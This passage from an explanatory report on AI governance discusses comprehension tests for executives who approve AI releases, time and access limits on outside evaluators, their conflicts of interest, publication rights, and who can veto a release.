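The person who gives final approval to a release may have neither written nor reviewed the safety case, and Barrett and colleagues worry that this person may not understand it. In the past, a team could hardly write a good safety case without understanding the system, so the document was evidence that somebody did. It is weaker evidence when developers are in a hurry and AI models write much of the text.

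In August 2026 they proposed that decision-makers demonstrate five abilities:

| Ability | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Reason | Put the safety case away and reconstruct how the system could cause harm |
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague, who then has to restate its hazards and controls correctly |
| Predict | State which claims would weaken if, for example, the people checking the code had half as much time |
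| Challenge | Find two or three planted errors without knowing how many there are |
| Revise | Assume that a key measurement is unreliable, and work out the smallest change that would restore support for the conclusion |

Decision-makers would have to show these abilities for the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the choice of question, since somebody could understand everything else and still answer the wrong question. Nobody can master every detail, so they could rely on an expert for some parts, if they say where they do so and why the expert deserves their trust. They would also keep a list of what they don't understand, noting whether the decision depends on each item.

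The "challenge" test corresponds to finding flaws, and the "revise" test to producing an alternative. The "reason" test resembles independent construction, except that the person has already read the case. One prediction test is especially hard to pass by memorising the document, because an expert prepares six changes to the system and keeps them secret until the day of the test. The candidate has to get at least five right or give good reasons for the answers.

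Nobody has yet taken these tests. Barrett and colleagues designed them during a 12-week exercise in which four people played the parts of expert and decision-maker, and each person worked on only one of the four subjects. They had not yet written a test of revision for the safety argument itself. They report that preparing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write. One of them warned that people can feel they understand a good argument before they do.

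The scoring also needs work. To pass one of the planted-error tests, a candidate has to find and explain every error, and well-argued false alarms don't count against them. The test includes no sound documents, so someone who objects to nearly everything could pass. At least one of the other tests has decision-makers mark themselves. Adding sound documents and independent markers would fix much of this and make the tests useful for testing reviewers too. If the same people took all five tests, the results would show how often someone who can challenge an argument can also revise it.

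### Access, time and payment

Even excellent reviewers can't do much in four days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published at the end of September 2026, describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra before its release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio, having already cut back its plans, got only four. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The review of DeepMind's safety case, which involved no testing, took about four person-months.

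SecureBio's experience was typical. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A developer could avoid the rush by bringing reviewers in while it is still writing the safety case. The reviewers could then also question the plan before anyone has paid for the tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further by using "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. This access would help reviewers find hazards that no document mentions. But people who spend months alongside the developer's staff may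 come to share their assumptions, so it would be sensible for an embedded team to write its own hazard list in the first week, and for someone outside the company to check its conclusions.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet this standard, because it and Anthropic already have a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits, which would use their own money.

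Reviewers who refuse payment can still have conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on friendly terms with them. It also shares a building with some of their staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has spent his career in the field, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. He is surely right, so the practical aim is to disclose these ties and include some reviewers without them.

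There is good experimental evidence from factories that how auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid those auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limits, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, and repeating a pollution measurement is much easier than checking a verdict on an AI model. Still, AI companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the reviewers.

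### Publication and the power to stop a release

Reviewers and developers should settle publication rights before the work starts, when neither side knows whether the findings will be embarrassing. The contract can let the developer remove specific kinds of information, such as security details, but not block the review or rewrite its conclusions. Current terms give developers more control than this. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's 2026 reviews of its risk reports. According to Tom's Guide, when METR later assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

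A published objection may still not stop a release. None of the embedded-evaluator arrangements, as NPR and Tom's Guide describe them, lets an outsider stop one. OpenAI's procedure for training runs gives several senior leaders a veto, but they all work for OpenAI. Six companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" in the accord they signed at the White House in September, but the accord is voluntary.

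NPR reported that no law required outside evaluation, although Illinois's SB 315 may be an exception. According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

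Critics with a veto might reject too much, because they would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product. A company that could choose its critics would also look for lenient ones. It would be better to give the veto to the adjudicator, preferably someone the company can't dismiss for a decision it dislikes. Until a law provides for that, a company could adopt a weaker rule on its own. It would not release a model while a doubt that would defeat the safety case remained unresolved, unless a named executive overrode the doubt and published the reason.
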